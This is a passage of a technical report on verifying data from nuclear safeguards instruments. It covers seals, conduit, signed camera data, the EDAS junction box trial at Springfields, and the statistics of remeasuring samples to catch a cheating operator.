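The detector produces a raw electrical signal, which other electronics turn into numbers and sign. Before signing, nothing in the signal distinguishes a genuine reading from a false one. Tolk and colleagues therefore require an enclosure around everything that handles unsigned data, and around the stored keys. For cables, this means tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe whose surface and joints show whether anyone has opened it.

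In the plant where workers had to add several hundred metres of conduit, the designers had put the electronics far from the sensors and run ordinary cable between them. Nobody noticed the problem until the building was up. Workers can pull a cable through only a limited length of pipe, so they had to divide the route into sections joined by junction boxes, and each box needed a seal. Tolk and colleagues report that installing the conduit cost much more than it would have during construction.

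Inspectors also had to keep checking the plant's conduit for as long as it was in use. If the conduit were 300 metres long and 5 centimetres across, with a junction box every 30 metres, they would have about 47 square metres of surface and nine boxes to check. Tolk and colleagues call for both systematic and random inspection of every tamper-indicating surface. The operator must provide an escort for each inspection and put up scaffolding to reach some of the surfaces.

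If the designers had placed the electronics 3 metres from the sensor, the same pipe would have had a surface of less than half a square metre and needed no intermediate boxes. Signed data could have travelled the remaining 297 metres through ordinary cable. Someone could still cut the cable, but the IAEA would notice that the data had stopped, and nobody without the signing key could insert a false reading. Tolk and colleagues conclude that this arrangement would have avoided much of the conduit. Electronics can't always be placed this close to the sensor, because radiation or heat there can damage them and a technician has to be able to reach them.

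### Repairs, updates and removal

When the IAEA and the operator share a detector, the operator may open it only with an inspector present, even for a trivial fault. IAEA staff must do all maintenance on security-critical parts, which saves the operator the expense but can delay repairs.

Designers can reduce the inconvenience by keeping security-critical parts separate from those that wear out. The EOSS seal has its main batteries in an outer housing, so a technician can change them without opening the protected electronics. The IAEA's newer surveillance camera keeps its sensitive parts and data in a sealed core module, and other people can replace the parts outside it without putting the data in doubt. According to the IAEA's handbook, inspectorates and states can share the camera without additional security measures. In 2025 the IAEA reported that state authorities had supplied cameras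 and related hardware for installing and maintaining joint-use equipment.

Software updates are harder to separate in this way, since a small change to a program can affect everything the instrument does. Tolk and colleagues expect that IAEA staff will usually install updates after the agency approves them. The need for approval is inconvenient and also creates a security risk. If a vendor publishes a patch for a serious flaw, the detector remains exposed while the IAEA reviews the patch, but installing it at once would put unreviewed code into a trusted instrument. If the operator is willing to accept an encrypted outside connection to equipment in its plant, the IAEA may be able to install updates without a visit, which shortens the delay after approval.

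Haddal and colleagues advise against sending equipment back to the vendor for repair, because someone there could modify it. If the IAEA has no alternative, it would be sensible to treat the returned detector much like a new one.

Retired equipment still needs protection. It may contain data and settings, and an adversary can study its enclosure to learn how similar instruments work. An adversary who had already interfered with the equipment could also learn whether the IAEA had noticed. Haddal and colleagues recommend that the IAEA erase the data and software and keep custody of the equipment until destroying it under controlled conditions.

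### After a suspected compromise

Tolk and colleagues require every safeguards system to have a recovery plan for how the IAEA will re-establish that the system is authentic if someone may have compromised it. They do not prescribe the steps, but the other protections suggest most of them. Technicians would compare the hardware with the approved design, or replace it, then check the hash of a software copy stored offline and reinstall from that copy. They would then issue new keys, test the detector against a known source and seal it again. If only the seal had failed, they might need to do less, but they would first have to establish that nothing else had changed.

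These steps make future readings usable but cannot restore trust in earlier ones. Suppose inspectors found the enclosure intact on 1 March and damaged on 1 June. With only a passive seal, they would have to doubt all three months of readings. If an active sensor had recorded an opening on 20 May, and they could trust its record, they would have to doubt only the last twelve days. The IAEA would also have lost continuity of knowledge for the period in doubt, meaning its unbroken assurance that the material was still what inspectors had last verified, and it might have to measure the plutonium again.

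Inspectors need access to do any of this. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that it had stopped all in-field verification in Iran in February 2026. Inspectors can learn nothing from a passive seal while they are away, even if it is intact. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, remote data collection and surveillance played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities. The IAEA put the worldwide availability of its electronic seals and monitoring systems above 99.9 per cent, but that figure measures how rarely the equipment fails, not how well it would resist tampering.

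### Doubts about seals

In *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, Johnston and Maerli (2003) questioned how much assurance the IAEA could take from its seals. Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that studied the weaknesses of such devices. He and Maerli objected that the IAEA had adopted equipment that US laboratories had developed for domestic use, including the metal cap seal. A domestic seal protects material in the owner's building, usually against a thief or a disloyal employee, whereas an IAEA seal has to withstand tampering by the facility's operator and its state.

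Johnston's team doubted that existing seals were good enough to justify leaving verification equipment and calibration standards unattended in inspected plants. The team also described protecting cameras and their enclosures as a largely unsolved problem, and was sceptical of sharing monitoring equipment between a state's own security system and international inspectors. Staff at US laboratories replied that they had modified the seals before the IAEA used them. Johnston's team examined the modified seals and judged the changes very minor.

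The IAEA has since answered part of this criticism. Its 2011 handbook states that an independent body assesses every authorised sealing system for vulnerabilities, and the newer cameras and electronic seals have active protection that the metal cap lacks. But the IAEA was still replacing metal caps more than twenty years after Johnston and Maerli wrote. According to an article carried by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the IAEA is concerned that someone could bypass and repair its seals or counterfeit them. Engineers at Sandia responded with a prototype made of material that visibly "bruises" when someone tampers with it. Smartt argues in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that seals have to keep improving because adversaries keep improving too.

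Inspectors can compensate for imperfect seals by using several protections, which are more useful if they are of different kinds, because the adversary has to solve a new problem for each. Suppose a seal reveals tampering 60 per cent of the time, and a cheat has to get past four of them. If each attempt were independent, the chance of passing all four unnoticed would be 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or less than 3 per cent. But if all four are the same model, a state that has learned to defeat one can probably defeat the rest, and its chance may be close to 40 per cent. Four identical seals could therefore add little protection against the adversary the IAEA assumes.

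How much the IAEA needs from a seal also depends on what happens when one is damaged. Johnston and Maerli note that inspectors need clear and substantial evidence before they accuse a state, and a scratched housing rarely provides that, though it can give them a reason to measure the material again. A seal that still looks intact after tampering is more dangerous, especially on a container that nobody wants to reopen. In 2024 inspectors in Canada used a laser system to compare the surfaces of spent fuel casks with earlier scans, looking for signs that someone had cut and re-welded the metal. This method can reveal damage that a seal on the lid would miss, but only if the earlier scan recorded an untouched cask.

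## Signing data at the sensor and copying an operator's signal

An enclosure protects a reading only while the reading is inside it. The data then usually travel along cables and through computers that the operator can reach, and the IAEA relies on cryptography to reveal any change. How well this works depends mainly on where along the route the instrument signs the data and who holds the keys.

### From a voltage to a signed record

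Suppose a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride rests on a scale, and the load cells produce 18.24 millivolts. A converter turns the voltage into a whole number, and the scale's software uses stored calibration figures to convert that number to a weight of 9,120 kg. The software then creates a record of the weight, the scale's identity, the time and a running count, such as 5,017. It hashes the record and signs the hash with the private key. If the weight is confidential, the software encrypts the record and signature before sending them down the cable.

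The inspector's computer decrypts the message, recalculates the hash and uses the scale's public key to check that the signature matches. It also checks that record 5,017 follows record 5,016. Without the count, someone who controlled the cable could remove a record without invalidating the remaining signatures. The scale can also send signed "heartbeat" messages at regular intervals, so the inspector can tell a day with no cylinders from a day when the scale was switched off.

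Tolk and Zendel expect data authentication to establish the origin and integrity of the data, and that the sensor collected them in the right period. The signature is good evidence of origin only if the private key has never left the scale. Evidence of when the data were collected depends on the scale's clock. If a record arrives within seconds, the inspector can compare its timestamp with another clock, but an inspector who collects three months of stored records has to trust the scale's clock.

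A signature cannot reveal a false measurement or a change made before signing, for example to the calibration figures. In *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication* (2010), Ross, Baldwin and colleagues therefore argued that the ideal place to sign is the chip that converts the sensor's signal into numbers. They did not think this was possible in the short term, so they accepted the instrument's data port as a compromise and asked for a short cable inside tamper-indicating conduit.

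Tolk and Zendel count any unencrypted data that leave an enclosure as shared. Encryption prevents this, but someone watching the cable can still see messages passing and so tell whether the instrument is working.

### One camera, several inspectorates

When cryptography protects data, trust in the data depends largely on the keys. Coram, Hymel and colleagues (2014), in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, warn that key management can be the critical weakness in protecting safeguards data. Managing keys is harder when several parties use one instrument, because each needs to check the data and some may be allowed to read only part of them.

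The IAEA's newer surveillance camera, which has the sealed core module, is part of the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). The IAEA spent more than five years developing the system with other inspectorates, member states and manufacturers. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, reported that it would replace more than 1,200 cameras over the next four to five years, and that several inspectorates and states could share its data and review it independently. The cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more (Fournier, 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*).

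Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes how the NGSS camera signs each image and then encrypts it before it leaves the housing. The private signing key stays in the camera, and an inspectorate acts as the certificate authority. The camera can also use a separate key pair to protect its communications, and can generate the certificate request for that pair itself, so the pair's private key never has to exist outside the camera.

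Reading the images requires different keys. The camera can provide up to four virtual channels from its single sensor and hold a separate encryption certificate for each. Each certificate contains a recipient's public key, and only that recipient's private key can decrypt what the camera encrypts with it. If the IAEA and Euratom each had a channel, each could decrypt its own images and then check the camera's signature on them, without sharing private keys. An operator whose network carried the images could not read them.

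Receiving data from the camera requires only a certificate, but giving it commands, including changes to its settings, also requires a password. Other devices can receive the encrypted images without having a key to read them, so the system can keep copies on both the camera's memory card and separate storage units.

Two inspectorates would still have to decide who acts as certificate authority. If the IAEA did, Euratom would have to trust the IAEA that a particular public key belonged to the camera. Euratom could avoid this by recording the key itself, for instance when technicians from both bodies were present at installation.

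Like the EOSS seal, the camera destroys its keys if someone tampers with the housing. It stores its private keys encrypted under one master key, so erasing the master key makes them all useless. Images from before the tampering should remain usable, because the inspectorates hold the private keys needed to decrypt them and the public key needed to check their signatures. But an accidental trigger also stops the camera from producing evidence until a technician can attend to it.

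A fault in a review program could mislead every inspectorate that uses it, even if their keys are independent. Inspectors used a modified version of the program GARS to decrypt NGSS images and check their signatures. In *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, Pekkarinen reports that several inspectorates have used GARS for more than two decades and presents a successor.

When a partner receives data can matter as much as whether it may read them. Suppose a container holds 10.00 kg of plutonium, but measurement error makes the IAEA's instrument read 9.95 kg. An operator who saw that reading first could declare 9.95 kg and remove the unrecorded 50 grams. The declaration would then match both the instrument and what remained in the container. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the operator to declare before seeing the instrument's reading.

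The IAEA automated this rule in 2009. The operator or state authority submits an encrypted declaration, and a computer at the IAEA decrypts it and checks the keys, the configuration and the quality of the data. The system releases the IAEA's data for that plant only if the declaration passes. According to the IAEA's equipment handbook, the agency does not normally give detailed safeguards information to individual states, and the head of the Department of Safeguards has to approve each arrangement for sharing remote monitoring data.

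### What inspectors and operators want from a copy

The NGSS camera was built to sign its data, but most scales and barcode readers in nuclear plants were not. Secure branching adds signing to such equipment without replacing it. A small device on the operator's cable copies the signal, signs the copy and sends it to the inspector, while the original continues to the operator's computer.

The most fully documented example is the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which Sandia developed with Euratom and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. According to *AS41* (Thomas and Hymel, 2016), the US Department of Energy and Euratom drafted the first plan in June 2006, and the partners demonstrated the concept at the centre's site in Ispra, Italy, in April 2010. That version met the inspectors' main needs but did little to reassure operators. The team then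 consulted the operator of the Springfields fuel plant in north-west England and redesigned the device.

In 2013 Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, listed what each side required:

| Party | Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Accurate | The copy matches the operator's signal bit for bit |
| Inspector | Complete | The copy includes everything that passes in either direction |
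| Inspector | Authentic | The data come unchanged from the agreed point on the cable |
| Inspector | Meaningful | The inspector can interpret the data as the operator does |
| Inspector | Confidential | Outsiders cannot read the data |
| Operator | Non-interfering | The device never drops, delays or alters the original signal |
| Operator | Fail-safe | The signal continues if the device fails or loses power |
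| Operator | Benign | The inspector cannot use the device to control the instrument |
| Operator | Consistent with standards | The device meets the technical standards that apply to the instrument |
| Operator | Bypass option | The operator can take the device out of the line at any time |

A complete copy includes traffic in both directions, because the operator's computer may send commands to the instrument as well as receive readings from it. If a command reset a scale's zero point, for instance, the same reading would afterward correspond to a different weight.

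Cryptography cannot ensure that the data means what the inspector thinks it means. Thomas and colleagues give the deliberately exaggerated example of an operator who has secretly agreed that "on" means "off". The inspector would receive perfect copies of the messages and misunderstand them all. To discover this, the inspector would have to compare the messages with what the equipment was doing.

Some of the requirements also conflict. An operator who uses the bypass leaves the inspector with an incomplete copy. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) describes a less obvious conflict between accuracy and non-interference. The operator's instrument and the copying device run on separate clocks that drift apart slightly, so the device could occasionally misread a bit. One wrong bit can turn the letter P in a barcode into a Q. On many modern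 connections, a receiver that detects an error can request the message again, but the copying device cannot, because it must never interfere. The team tried for several months to provoke such an error and never saw one.

### The junction box and the packet's path

The EDAS junction box measures 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres and plugs into the operator's cable, preferably close to the sensor. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, July 2014) describes how the box keeps the two parties' electronics separate. The operator's signal wires run unbroken from one side of the box to the other. A tap on each monitored wire leads through a current-limiting resistor to a receiver, which reads the voltage as ones and zeros.

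The ones and zeros then cross an isolation barrier, which has no electrical connection between its two sides. A changing electric field carries them through a thin layer of insulation. Buffers at the barrier let signals travel only towards the inspector, and an isolated supply powers the receiver on the operator's side. The developers also tested the effect of a short circuit in the receiver and concluded that the operator's equipment would still recognise the signal.

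On the inspector's side of the barrier, a commercial computer about the size of a credit card collects the data into packets. It does not interpret the data, which keeps the software simple and lets the same device serve different instruments. Technicians set limits on the size of a packet and on how long the device may wait before closing it. A 20-character barcode takes about 20 milliseconds to arrive over a 9,600-bit-per-second line, so a time limit of 200 milliseconds would usually keep the whole code in one packet. A laser rangefinder that transmits continuously would fill one packet after another, and the inspector's computer would rejoin them.

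The box labels each packet with the time, a packet number, its own identity and the direction the data were travelling. It then signs and encrypts the packet and sends it over a USB cable to the inspector's computer, which decrypts it, checks the signature and stores the result. Euratom's review software, RADAR, converts the stored characters into weights and barcodes. The box also signs and encrypts its heartbeat messages.

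The box draws its power from the inspector's side. If that power fails, the operator's signal continues along the unbroken wires, but the box stops copying it, and the inspector loses whatever passes in the meantime. The box restarts automatically when the power returns. The missing heartbeats show the gap, but not what happened during it. The operator can also restore the original connection by unplugging the cable from both sides of the box and joining the two ends.

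### Nine months at Springfields

Before the field trial, Sandia tested the prototypes against both sets of requirements, the Joint Research Centre examined their electrical safety, and Euratom connected them to RADAR. The testers found several software faults. After the developers corrected them, the prototypes passed every test.

The trial ran from March to November 2015 at a portal through which cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave the Westinghouse plant at Springfields. One box copied the signal from the barcode scanner that identified each cylinder, and another copied the weights from the scale. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boxes captured 698 barcode events and 663 weighings. The team compared these with the operator's records and found that the copies were 100 per cent accurate. Euratom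 called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

This is good evidence that the boxes copied reliably under working conditions. If their error rate had been one in 450 events, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,361 events would have been about 5 per cent. But a comparison with the operator's own records cannot show that the weights were right. If the operator's equipment had sent a false weight, it would have appeared in both sets of records and counted as a match.

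This limit mattered more because the box was connected after the weighing terminal. The scale sent its readings to the terminal continuously, but the box copied only what the terminal sent onwards when the plant's system asked for a weight. If a reading had been changed inside the terminal, the box would have copied the changed reading. If staff had put a cylinder on the scale without requesting a reading, the box would have recorded nothing. The operator and the project team had agreed on this position, which resembles the arrangement at Georges Besse II.

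Inspectors could not tell from a single correct weight whether a cylinder was full or empty, arriving or leaving, or just being weighed again. The barcodes let them link weighings of the same cylinder. If a cylinder weighed 2,900 kg on 3 March and 650 kg on 20 April, it had probably arrived full, delivered 2,250 kg of uranium hexafluoride, and left empty about seven weeks later. With enough of these records, inspectors could estimate how much material the plant processed and which cylinders were still inside.

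Operators may be less comfortable with these estimates than with the individual readings. Before the trial, Thomas and colleagues noted that a plant might consider some of the combined information sensitive, and that both sides needed to understand what inspectors could infer from it. Even if an agreement lists only "barcodes" and "weights", inspectors could use them to work out the plant's rate of production.

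### Faults and what followed

Despite the perfect match, the trial also exposed weaknesses. Hymel and Thomas (2016) reported in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* that the box's clock reset whenever the box lost power. Until someone corrected the clock, the box could put a valid signature on a packet with the wrong time.

The box also could not detect whether the operator had disconnected the signal cable. An operator could have bypassed the box, moved an undeclared cylinder through the portal and plugged the cable back in. The heartbeats would have continued, so the inspector would have seen what looked like a period with no activity. The trial version could also tap no more than four signals on the nine-pin connectors, so an operator might have sent the real readings along an unmonitored wire and false ones along a wire the box was copying.

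Hymel and Thomas also wanted better cryptography and a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect the keys. The trial version had a plastic case and kept its private key on the small commercial computer, so anyone who opened the case and copied the key could have signed false data. The box also sent its public key to the inspector's computer when the two first connected. Unless someone had checked that key through a separate channel, an impostor could have connected a different box with a different key.

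Sandia's next version addressed each of these faults. It reports a disconnected cable and any activity on unused wires, so the operator cannot bypass the box unnoticed. A battery preserves the time and the private key during a power cut. The clock is accurate to five parts in a million, or about two minutes over nine months. A separate chip handles the cryptography and destroys its key within about 50 microseconds of detecting tampering. The box and the inspector's computer also authenticate each other's keys before agreeing on an encryption key.

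These protections are cheap to build, at roughly $267 a box for the trial version and $366 for the new one in a batch of ten. Hymel and Thomas put the computer at $56, the enclosure at $150, and the circuit board with its parts at about $61 for the trial version and $160 for the new one. These figures exclude installation, the inspector's computer and the vulnerability assessment that an inspectorate would probably want before relying on the device, and those could easily cost more than the hardware.

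The signatures are also quick to compute. The new chip takes about 5 milliseconds to sign 128 kilobytes of data, which take about 700 milliseconds to arrive over the fastest line the box supports.

In December 2016 Sandia was discussing a commercial version with manufacturers, one of which was evaluating the system under a test licence. Sandia's patent *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods*, filed in November 2017, covers the branching method. In 2019 Finch and colleagues listed EDAS among existing systems for sharing data and described it as field tested at Springfields. There appears to be no public record of an inspectorate using EDAS routinely, more than a decade after the trial. The trial showed that the technique was feasible, but it gives no evidence of how the box would perform over many years or against an operator trying to defeat it.

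### A complement to inspectors' own instruments

*Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) describes EDAS as a complement to independent instruments, useful for resolving anomalies and as a backup if other equipment fails. The developers never proposed that it replace inspectors' own equipment. If an inspectorate's camera recorded a cylinder leaving on a day when the operator had declared no shipment, the copied barcode and weight could help inspectors identify the cylinder and determine whether it was full. If the camera failed, the same data would provide some information about the missing period.

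This role is modest because the inspector's control begins at the junction box. The operator still owns, calibrates and repairs the scale. The box can prevent the operator from sending one figure to the inspector and another to its own computer, provided the computer's figure comes through the monitored wires. It does not protect against a scale that sends the same false figure to both. Under the IAEA's policy, inspectors would ordinarily use such data only to check consistency.

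Copying the signal can still make cheating harder. An operator who falsifies records at the end of the month can choose figures that agree with each other. If a signed copy leaves the plant at each weighing, the operator has to choose the false figure immediately and make every later reading fit it. This helps more when inspectors have their own cameras or samples, because a false weight that contradicts those is much riskier for the operator than one that only has to agree with the operator's other instruments.

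Thomas suggests that branching might be useful in several situations. One is where equipment, such as a crane or scale, may leave no space for an inspector's duplicate. Branching could also add signatures and encryption to an old instrument that transmits unprotected data, without a redesign. A box could give one inspectorate a copy of data from another's instrument. It could also monitor the port through which technicians change the settings of the inspectors' own safeguards equipment, and record any attempt to reconfigure that equipment or modify its firmware.

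In its research plan for 2012 to 2023, the IAEA also called for secure and minimally intrusive ways to use operators' systems, and rated the need as highly urgent.

### Cranes at an encapsulation plant

Operators may have less to lose from sharing data at an encapsulation plant, which seals spent fuel into canisters. Finch and colleagues recommended this kind of plant for joint use, and their study follows a Swedish design. A crane lifts fuel assemblies from storage, and inspectors make a final measurement of the nuclear material. The assemblies are then dried and placed in a canister. Automatic vehicles carry the canister between stations where machines fit and weld the lid, test the weld and clean the surface.

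Finch and colleagues propose matching each change in weight with a movement in a particular direction, which would let inspectors follow the items almost in real time after the final measurement. If an assembly left storage and no corresponding weight reached the canister station, inspectors could ask about it before the machines welded the lid. Finch and colleagues also think the data could make inspections shorter or less frequent.

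Recording the crane's lift of each assembly would be more informative than recording its lift of the full canister. If a canister holds 12 assemblies of 300 kg each and weighs 25 tonnes when loaded, a 1 per cent error in weighing it would be 250 kg, nearly the weight of one assembly. The same percentage error would be only 3 kg for an assembly weighed separately. Neither weighing would reveal a dummy of the right weight, so the crane data could support the earlier nuclear measurement but could not replace it.

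A competitor can learn how a plant performs from weights recorded at Georges Besse II or Springfields, but much less from the weight of a fuel assembly and its route to a canister. Inspectors can also count the separate items handled in encapsulation, whereas uranium in a processing plant moves through pipes and changes form. The designers of a new plant could build signing electronics into the cranes instead of adding boxes later. However, Finch and colleagues presented a design study, and operators have not yet had to accept these measures on the cranes they need to keep a plant running.

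## Testing whether the measurement is true

A junction box on an operator's cable will copy and sign a weight even if it is false. To detect a false weight, inspectors have to compare the reading with something the operator does not control or cannot predict, such as a reference item they have kept under seal or a second measurement of an item they chose at random.

At Los Alamos, Hatcher, Hsue and Russo organised these tests into a framework in *Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (1982). The IAEA had recently begun to study whether it could use operators' instruments in large plants to assay items, or measure how much nuclear material they contain. An inspector has to know that the sample is genuine, that the instrument's result for it is right, and that nobody changed the result afterwards. Other researchers had worked on protecting samples and data,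 but Hatcher and colleagues found almost nothing in the literature about checking whether the result was right.

### Faults before fraud

Hatcher and colleagues stress that an odd result is more likely to come from a broken instrument or a mistake than from tampering. If, for instance, faults and mistakes spoiled one assay in 200 and tampering falsified one in 20,000, inspectors would see 100 accidental anomalies for every deliberate one. They could not investigate every anomaly as suspected fraud, and they could easily mistake the deliberate one for another fault.

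The inspector starts with the operator's measurement control programme, the routine tests that show whether an instrument is working. A good programme tests often for simple, common failures and less often for complicated ones. The operator's staff know the instrument well and can build many of these tests into its software, so their programme is useful even to an inspector who does not trust them. But it generally will not detect sophisticated tampering.

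Someone tampering with an instrument can disable it at a crucial moment, shift its calibration by a fixed amount, or add noise so that the larger measurement error hides a real loss. The hardest case is an instrument whose behaviour changes from one measurement to the next. Hatcher and colleagues imagine a "button under the table" that makes the instrument read correctly for test items and incorrectly for the plant's own material. Until inspectors have ruled this out, they cannot assume that an instrument that passes a calibration test will also measure the plant's material correctly.

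### Reference standards and blind samples

The IAEA can verify a set of reference standards, items that contain a known amount of nuclear material, and keep them under seal at the plant. If the instrument reads 550 g for a 500 g standard, it is reading 10% too high. This check exposes a fixed change in calibration, but an operator who alters readings by holding down a hidden button can release it while the standard is being measured.

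Inspectors can make this harder by concealing what they are measuring. They might send the same item through the instrument twice under different labels. The gap between the two results shows how precise the instrument is, so these "blind samples" help expose added noise. They cannot reveal a consistent error, because an instrument that always reads a tenth too high will be wrong by the same amount both times.

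A blind standard is a reference item hidden among the plant's own items, which the inspector identifies only after the measurement. Hatcher and colleagues found the idea appealing but hard to carry out, because the operator may have a covert way of recognising the standard. A slightly heavier container could reveal it. A regulator who sent a known test workload to an AI chip would have the same difficulty.

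In another method, called add-a-gram, the inspector measures an unknown item, adds a small standard to it, and measures it again. Suppose an instrument reads 990 g for a container that holds 900 g. If the instrument inflates everything by a tenth, adding a 100 g standard will raise the reading by 110 g, to 1,100 g. If it instead adds a fixed 90 g to every result, the reading will rise by the correct 100 g, to 1,090 g, and the inspector will not detect the error. Even in the first case, the inspector may have to repeat the test. If each reading has a standard error of 5 g, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 7 g, so a single discrepancy of 10 g could be chance.

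Hatcher and colleagues concluded that seals, visual inspection and substitution work against the widest range of real-time tampering. Inspectors can look at simple, accessible parts and seal parts that rarely need maintenance. For a complex part that staff need access to, it may be best to substitute an equivalent kept in IAEA custody. They thought replacing an instrument's software was generally simpler than inspecting it.

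### Random settings and a trusted copy

A hidden switch that makes an instrument give false readings could now be a few lines of code. Li, Vavrek and Peisert wrote such code to test a way of detecting it (*Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, 2026). Their code duplicated about half of the gamma rays the detector had recorded, but only when the instrument's clock showed a Sunday. The duplicates could make a source look complete after someone had removed part of it. The code altered a standard software function while the program was running, so an inspector who read the source code would have found nothing wrong.

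Their test runs the instrument at random settings. They took 100 spectra from each detector, each a 30-second count of gamma rays sorted by energy. For every spectrum they chose the gain, the pulse width and the clock time at random. Since the clock could show any moment in the previous seven days, about one measurement in seven fell on a Sunday and triggered the attack. They then ran the same sequence of settings on a different detector, which played the part of a "golden copy" that an inspectorate would keep in its own laboratory, and compared each pair of spectra:

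χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*x*<sub>j</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub>)² / (*x*<sub>j</sub> + *y*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> and *y*<sub>j</sub> are the two detectors' counts in energy band *j*, and *J* is the number of bands. The value rises as the spectra diverge.

Even without an attack, two detectors never match exactly, and most pairs gave values between about 3 and 15. But these values followed a curve that depended on the pulse width, and the attacked measurements were clearly above it. This held even when the detectors came from different manufacturers and one dated from 1985 or earlier. An earlier version of the method compared a detector only with its own past behaviour, whereas a golden copy also lets inspectors devise new tests after the detector has left their custody.

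Li and colleagues tried only three detectors and one strength of attack, and they identified the attacked measurements by eye. Damage or wear could produce the same anomaly, so a positive result is a reason to investigate rather than proof of tampering. Detection also depends on what triggers the malicious code. A hundred random clock times will almost certainly include a Sunday, but they would miss a window of one hour a week about 55 per cent of the time. Code triggered by something the inspector had not thought to vary would go undetected.

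### Measuring a random selection again

Hatcher and colleagues call all of these methods internal authentication, because they examine the instrument. In external authentication, inspectors check the instrument's results. They obtain a copy of the results for every item, then remeasure a random sample of the items with portable equipment or at the IAEA's laboratory. The comparison reflects calibration errors, random errors and any tampering, and the inspectors do not need to know how the operator's instrument works. Hatcher and colleagues compare this to customs officers asking travellers to declare their goods and then searching a few of the travellers. The inspectors must not reveal which items they have selected until they have the results, or the operator could take care to report those items honestly.

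If *d* of *N* results are false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no false result. For a store of 200 containers with 20 false results, an inspector who checks 14 will miss them all with probability (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (167/187), or about 22 per cent. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 78 per cent. Checking 27 containers would raise it to 95 per cent. But if only one result were false, checking 14 would find it just 7 per cent of the time.

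The IAEA (1982) turned the calculation round in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. It starts from *M*, the amount of material it wants to be able to detect, and the average amount *x* in each item. A cheat who empties whole items must falsify *M*/*x* of them. If β is the acceptable chance of missing them all, the number to check is approximately

*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>*x*/*M*</sup>)

In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 items containing 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. They need to check 470 items, or about 4 per cent. In another, 360 items of powder contain 0.375 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg. Only about 21 falsified items could hide this loss, so inspectors need to check 48, or 13 per cent.

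Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula never gives a sample size more than three above the exact number in any case relevant to safeguards. For the 200 containers, it gives 28 instead of 27. A cheat also gains little by spreading the loss across different kinds of material. In the manual's three examples of dividing the 1,500 kg among seven groups of items, the chance of missing every falsified item stays between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent.

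These calculations assume that inspectors recognise a false result whenever they check it. But a cheat could take a little from every item. Removing 8 kg from the 360 powder items would mean taking about 22 g, or 6 per cent, from each. An instrument with a random error of 5 per cent could not reliably detect this in a single item. Inspectors following the IAEA's manual therefore combine the differences between the operator's figures and their own. Over 48 items, the random error in the average difference falls from about 19 g to less than 3 g, so a shortfall of 22 g becomes detectable. Averaging does not reduce an error common to all of the inspectors' measurements. An instrument that read 3 per cent too high throughout would hide half of the loss.

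Remeasurement also depends on getting a genuine sample. *Data Validation and Security for Reprocessing* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypothetical plant where a pneumatic tube carries small canisters of solution to a laboratory several hundred metres away. Someone intercepts a canister at a hidden point along the tube, dilutes the solution slightly and sends it on. The laboratory measures the diluted solution accurately, but the result understates the concentration in the tank, which allows the operator to divert small amounts from it. The paper proposes using sealed canisters with unique marks, and possibly enclosing the tube in tamper-indicating conduit.

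Inspectors who have good measurements of their own can still use the operator's unverified ones. *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) estimates that, at a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, inspectors relying on their own data would have a 97 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from the separation process over seven days. If they used the operator's unverified measurements, they would also have to test for falsification, and the chance would fall to 94 per cent. This small drop assumes that the inspectors' data are sound and that their measurements are about as precise as the operator's. If the same loss took place over a year, measurement errors would accumulate, and even inspectors using only their own data would have just a 20 per cent chance of detecting it.

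### Declaring before seeing the answer

The rule that an operator must declare before seeing the inspector's reading also keeps the inspector's alarms useful. For example, an operator might plan to declare 1,000 g for an item that really holds 990 g. The inspector's instrument has a standard error of 5 g, and an alarm sounds if the reading is more than 15 g below the declaration. A correctly declared item would set off the alarm only about once in 740 measurements.

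If the operator must declare 1,000 g before seeing the reading, any reading below 985 g triggers the alarm. The true mass is 990 g, so the alarm sounds when the reading is more than one standard error too low, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. An operator who sees the reading first can avoid the alarm every time. If the instrument shows 992 g, the operator declares 1,000 g. If it shows 983 g, the operator declares 997 g, and the 14 g gap is too small to trigger the alarm. The 3 g missing from the operator's books can pass as ordinary measurement error.

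The difference grows with the number of items. An operator that took 10 g from each of 20 such items and had to declare first would have a 97 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm, if the measurement errors were independent. If it saw the readings first, it could take the same 200 g without setting off any. Tolk and Zendel add that a partner might never receive some of the data, even after declaring. An operator could learn from old readings that an instrument always reads 8 g too high, and use this in later declarations.

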